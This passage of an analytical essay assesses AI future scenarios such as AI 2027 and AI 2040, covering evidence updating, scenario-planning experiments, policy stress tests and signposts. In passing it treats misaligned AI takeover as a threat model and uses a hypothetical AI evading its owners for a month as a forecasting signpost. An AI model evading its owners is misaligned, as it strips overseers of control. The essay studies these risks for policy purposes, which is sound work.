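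Both endings follow from the same early events, so a correct prediction about those events supports both equally. Suppose a reader considers three futures: the two endings and one in which progress soon levels off. She thinks a year of progress close to the forecast is three times as likely if AI is heading for a fast takeoff than if progress will soon level off. After such a year, she should triple the odds she gives each ending relative to levelling off, but keep the odds between the two endings the same.

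| Future | Before | Chance of such a year | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, then the race ending | 35% | 60% | 52.5% |
| Fast takeoff, then the slowdown ending | 15% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Progress levels off | 50% | 20% | 25% |

Fast takeoff has become much more likely, but the odds of the race ending over the slowdown ending are still 7 to 3. To better judge which ending is more likely, she needs evidence about how AI companies respond to warnings or how hard alignment is.

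The trunk's success doesn't fully support even the takeoff. People still did most AI research in 2025, so the year's results can't show what happens once AIs do it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when AI will match people at most kinds of work, because one thinks the tests measure something less important. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

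Mistakes in the trunk can matter more to the branches than what it gets right. For example, the authors found that the real lead is at most two months. This supports Harms's view that several companies would stay close together, which would make it much harder for the committee to choose to slow down.

### Testing a recommendation

Nobody can score Plan A in the same way. If the United States never offers China a deal, that doesn't make the advice wrong. The authors' odds that the plan will happen are an ordinary forecast, but the claim that it would turn out well can be tested directly only if somebody tries it.

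Even then the result would be hard to interpret. A disaster might follow from a bad plan or from officials carrying out a good one badly, and a success might mean only that alignment was easy. One attempt also can't show whether Lifland's estimate of a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover was too high, because either outcome is compatible with it.

People can still test many of the claims on which Plan A depends, most of them before 2029:

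- **The default future.** Anyone can compare the trunk of *AI 2040* with events, including its figures for AI agents in 2027 and data centres in 2028.
- **The equipment.** Engineers can try to cheat a data cap, a memory wipe or a network tap on real servers. If they succeed, the plan has to change, whatever governments want.
- **The chip count.** One country could register its own chips and have independent auditors try to find the ones left out. This would show how close to 99 per cent a count can get with willing owners, though not with a hostile state.
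- **The regulators.** A government could give assessors several models, some with hidden faults, and see which they approve. Plan A relies on regulators to recognise a dangerous AI, and this would measure how often they fail to recognise faults that somebody planted on purpose.

China's willingness to sign is harder to test. A smaller agreement, such as a joint inspection of one data centre on each side, would be better evidence than another war game, because real officials would have something to lose. Nobody can test in advance whether ten years of work would be enough to align a superintelligence. The best available evidence is whether alignment methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next, but the gap between an AI that matches human experts and one that far exceeds them may be larger than any researchers have dealt with before.

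## Judging whether a scenario is useful

An unlikely scenario can be useful, just as a fire drill is useful in a building that probably won't burn down. A very likely scenario can be useless if nobody would act differently after reading it. Readers should ask for evidence that fits the scenario's purpose. If it is meant to improve judgement, researchers can compare people who have read it with similar people who haven't. If it is meant to strengthen policies, somebody should be able to name a policy that failed in the story and that officials then changed. If it is meant to give early warning, it has to include signs that people can see while there is still time to act. Public attention is the easiest effect to measure, but it doesn't show that a scenario achieved any of these purposes.

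### Experiments on scenario planning

Governments have used scenario planning since the 1950s and companies since the 1960s, but MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* calls the evidence of its effect on executives' judgement "almost nonexistent". The few experiments have had conflicting results.

Supporters hope that scenarios reduce overconfidence. In a 1993 study, Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast things like profit margins and market shares, and give a range around each forecast to express their uncertainty. The students widened their ranges after using scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that this study had no control group. The students might have widened their ranges because they were thinking about the question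 a second time.

Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996). They gave each of 186 people zero, one or two scenarios, then asked for forecasts covering the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and reading more than one didn't reduce their confidence. The two studies may not contradict each other, because a person can feel surer of a forecast and still put a wide range around it.

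Phadnis and colleagues studied experts from business, government and universities whom American transport agencies had invited to help choose investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert judged every investment, then read one scenario, discussed it in a group and judged the investments again. The groups then presented their scenarios to one another, and the experts judged the investments a third time. At a state transport department, they had by then changed 55 per cent of 343 judgements. At a port, they had changed about 70 per cent of 285, but their average confidence was 81 per cent both before and after.

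These workshops had no control group either, and some people change their answers whenever they are asked twice, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their number. At the port, 47 per cent of changes after a single scenario were in an investment's favour. The figure was 63 per cent for investments that the expert's group had found useful in its scenario and 31 per cent for those it had found wasteful. Part of this link is automatic, because the same experts had voted on what was useful. But the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so the result suggests that a person who reads only the race ending of *AI 2027* may come to favour whatever would have helped in that future. Experts changed their most confident judgements less often. At the state department, they changed 36 per cent of these, compared with almost 70 per cent of the others.

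At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of funding 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside and decide later. After working through several scenarios, the experts chose the least flexible option 50 per cent of the time, down from 65 per cent before.

None of this shows that people judged the future more accurately, since nobody yet knows what America's ports will need in 30 years. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) avoided this problem by using made-up sales data. They showed 68 business students 20 weeks of sales for each of six products and asked them to forecast the next week. The sales varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students who saw only the sales figures were off by 17 units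 on average. Those who also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario were off by about 24, and they underestimated how much sales varied as badly as the other students did.

The students seem to have concentrated on whichever scenario matched the latest week's sales and discounted the other. Readers of AI scenarios could do the same, believing in the race ending after an alarming incident and in a plateau after a disappointing model. But news about AI is informative, unlike the latest week's sales in the experiment, so some change of mind is reasonable.

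Scenarios may do more to improve how people choose. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded, such as a 90 per cent chance of success or a 10 per cent chance of failure. In their experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decisions more than traditional planning tools. However, Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business game that players could win only by changing strategy. Players who had imagined several futures switched more readily, mainly because they came to believe in the new strategy, but the benefit depended on how well they had been doing before the switch.

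The freight workshops come closest to AI policy, since experts were advising real agencies about the next 30 years. But those experts knew from experience what a port does, and no official has that kind of experience with superintelligence. They also spent a whole day discussing several scenarios with people from other organisations, whereas someone who finds *AI 2027* online may read only that scenario and discuss it with no one. The experiments give a government some reason to work through several contrasting scenarios before committing itself, but little reason to expect one vivid story to make its officials better forecasters.

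### A stress test

A stress test checks how well a policy would do in each of several futures. In the invented example below, a government can **wait**, with light rules and wide use of AI. It can **prepare**, by registering chips and paying for monitoring equipment without limiting anything yet. Or it can **restrict** the computing power that companies use for training. Each policy gets a score from 0 to 100 in each future. The number in brackets is the policy's regret, which is how far its score falls below the best score in that future.

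| Future | Wait | Prepare | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 90 (0) | 70 (20) | 30 (60) |
| Steady progress | 70 (0) | 60 (10) | 50 (20) |
| Fast progress, with early warnings | 25 (55) | 50 (30) | 80 (0) |
| Fast progress, without warnings | 15 (65) | 40 (40) | 80 (0) |
| **Average score** | 50 | 55 | **60** |
| **Worst regret** | 65 | **40** | 60 |
| Average without the slow future | 37 | 50 | **70** |
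| Worst regret without the slow future | 65 | 40 | **20** |

Restricting has the best average. Preparing isn't the best policy in any of the four futures, but it has the smallest maximum regret, because it is never more than 40 points behind the best one. A government that could be badly wrong about the future might therefore prefer it.

If the analyst leaves out slow progress, restricting comes out best by both measures, because the table no longer includes the only future in which restricting does great damage. The government could not learn about that risk from the remaining rows. Comparing the five plans in *AI 2040* presents a similar problem, since they all start in a world where AI is about a year from taking over the programming in AI research. The Plateau, from the Centre for Future Generations, could supply the missing slow-progress scenario.

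The average also depends on how many versions of each future the analyst writes. If the analyst added a second slow future with the same scores, restricting would drop to an average of 54, and waiting and preparing would tie at 58. The worst regrets would stay the same. But a very unlikely future counts as much as a likely one when measuring worst regret, so an analyst could reject almost any policy by adding a strange enough future to the table.

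The British Government Office for Science designed *AI Scenarios 2030* for tests like this. It also wants officials to use the scenarios for contingency planning, for early warning and to challenge orthodox thinking. The stories leave out any new action by the British government, so an official can add a policy and ask what would happen. *AI 2040* is harder to use this way because the American government's policies drive each branch, so anyone testing a different policy would have to rewrite the story.

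The office doesn't estimate how likely its five scenarios are. A simple average across them would treat them as equally likely, whereas regret can be calculated without likelihoods. Progress is slow in two of the scenarios. In Slow Burn, AI disrupts less than people expected and security measures contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, labour displacement is considerable and security measures are less effective. A policy of waiting could do well in Slow Burn and badly in Open Frontier, so an official who included only one of them might get the wrong answer.

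Goodwin and Wright conclude in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that every method they reviewed, including scenario planning, has trouble anticipating rare events with large effects. They warn that scenario writers can stay too close to current economic conditions and media concerns. One of their remedies is to protect an organisation against bad surprises while leaving it free to benefit from good ones, which is roughly what preparing does in the example. The other is to have people challenge the organisation's thinking, for instance by appointing a devil's advocate.

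### Choosing signposts

A government that prepares will eventually have to decide whether to restrict AI. To decide, it needs signposts, which are observable events it chooses in advance because they would show which scenario is unfolding. A good signpost should change somebody's mind if it happens or if it fails to happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding such events. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts which events would change a forecast about a distant outcome, then arranged those events in a branching diagram of probabilities. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled general forecasters took part between May 2022 and October 2023. The distant outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus, a forecasting website, then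 invited the public to forecast the four most informative nearer-term questions and estimate the chance of the disaster given each possible answer.

For example, a forecaster making such a ranking might put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at 10 per cent and consider three possible events in 2027.

| Event in 2027 | Chance it happens | Takeover forecast if it does | Takeover forecast if it doesn't | Average change in forecast |
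|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI beats experts on a famous test | 50% | 12% | 8% | 2 points |
| An AI evades its owners for a month | 5% | 60% | 7.4% | 5 points |
| A trusted alignment method fails on new models | 30% | 24% | 4% | 8.4 points |

For the failed method, the last column is 30 per cent of a 14-point rise plus 70 per cent of a 6-point fall, with both counted as positive. The escape would change her mind most, but it probably won't happen. The test result will make headlines, but she will learn very little from it.

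In each row of the table, the two possible later forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average 10 per cent. So if an event would make her more worried, its absence must make her at least slightly less worried. Someone who would become more worried whether or not the event happened should already have a higher forecast.

Forecasters can also use these questions to find out why they disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes asking several people about the same outcome under many different conditions, then comparing which conditions change each person's forecast. If the failed alignment method would change one person's forecast by 20 points and another's by none, they probably disagree about how alignment works. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends telling decision-makers whether experts disagree about facts,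 theories or values, because more data will mainly settle disagreements about facts.

The question that changes a forecast most may not be the most useful one for a government. Suppose officials in the stress test put the chance of slow progress at 16 per cent and divide the rest equally among the other futures. Restricting then has the best average result, and would keep it unless the chance of slow progress rose above a third. One signpost is equally likely to move their estimate to 30 per cent or to 2 per cent, an average change of 14 points, but they would restrict in either case. Another has a 10 per cent chance of raising the estimate to 52 per cent and otherwise lowers it to 12. Its average change is only about 7 points, but it is more useful because it could raise the estimate enough to change their decision.

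A signpost also has to appear in time and be visible to the people who need it. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's study is whether anyone will shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050. That could happen far too late to help a president choosing a plan in 2029. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two nearer triggers for revising scenarios with long timelines: AI completing software projects that last several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test the first by giving an AI a project. For the second, they would have to rely on the companies and agree with them on what counts as half.

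### Attention and decisions

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and Axios says it created waves among AI researchers and the media. This attention doesn't show that the scenario changed any decisions, because an official can read a scenario and reject it, or agree with it and do what he would have done anyway. In July 2026, fifteen months after *AI 2027* came out, Axios described the Trump administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. By then officials had also seen what Anthropic's Mythos could do, which might have persuaded them without the scenario.

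Kokotajlo's reported testimony to the Senate on 30 September 2026 is better evidence of influence, since it means senators wanted to hear his advice. It is weaker evidence that Plan A persuaded them, because the limit on AI research he reportedly proposed was domestic and isn't part of *AI 2040*. The scenarios may have mattered mainly by making him someone senators would invite.

Senators were also hearing similar warnings from other people. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that Sanders had arranged a bipartisan briefing for 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, none of whom wrote either scenario. If the Senate eventually limits AI research, it will be hard to tell how much Kokotajlo's group contributed.

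The AI Futures Project has turned parts of Plan A into proposals that a government could adopt sooner, such as tracking chips now. Writing the plan in detail had this practical benefit, but the proposals are still the group's own. A bill that used one of them would be evidence of influence. An official could also provide evidence by showing what he had intended to do before he read the scenario, preferably with documents written at the time.

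The Government Office for Science has a similar gap in its evidence. It says that departments have widely used its first set of scenarios to stress-test policies and that demand is regular. Using scenarios this way goes beyond paying attention to them, but the foreword to the new set gives no example of a policy that changed as a result.

If Lifland's estimates are right, a scenario could be worth the effort even if it caused only a small shift from racing towards Plan A. But an equal shift towards racing would do as much harm.

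### Whether the story encourages the race

*AI 2027* says that the country that automates AI research first could soon dominate the world, and that China will steal American models to catch up. An official who believes all of this but dismisses the part about misaligned AI could come away more eager to race than before.

The payoffs used earlier to compare racing with a deal show how this could happen. Suppose he gives America a 75 per cent chance of winning, puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and values a deal at 60. He first thinks of AI as an ordinary technology, so he scores winning the race at 70 and losing at 50. The scenario convinces him that the stakes are much higher, and he changes them to 100 and 20.

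| What he believes | Value of racing | What he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stakes, 10% risk | 0.9 × 65 = 58.5 | The deal |
| High stakes, 10% risk | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | The race |
| High stakes, 30% risk | 0.7 × 80 = 56 | The deal |

The scenario turns a reader against the deal if it changes his view of the stakes but not of the danger. It has the intended effect only if he accepts its account of both.

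The AI Futures Project doesn't want a race, and it followed *AI 2027* with a scenario in which America ends one. Kokotajlo's arguments about dictatorship and war are a more direct answer to an official who thinks the AIs will be obedient, because they give him other reasons to fear a race. *AI 2027* can't have started the talk of a race, because Alexandr Wang's "AI War" advertisement appeared about ten weeks earlier. But the scenario may have made the prize for winning easier to imagine.

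A vivid story can also fix a date in people's minds. Seven months after *AI 2027* came out, its authors had to explain that the title gave only their most likely year. A government that took the date literally might rush through a bad law. If 2028 arrives and nothing has happened, voters who remember the date might ignore the next warning. Reading a second scenario with a later date would help some people, but the sales experiment suggests that others would choose whichever story fitted the latest news.

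Researchers could test both objections fairly cheaply by randomly giving several hundred officials the race ending, a slow-progress scenario, both or neither. Before and after, they would ask the officials when AI research will be automated, how much winning matters, how dangerous racing is and whether they would support a deal. The officials who read nothing would be the control group that the freight workshops lacked. If those who read the race ending came to expect this automation sooner and to care more about winning, but didn't think racing was any more dangerous, the critics would have a strong case.
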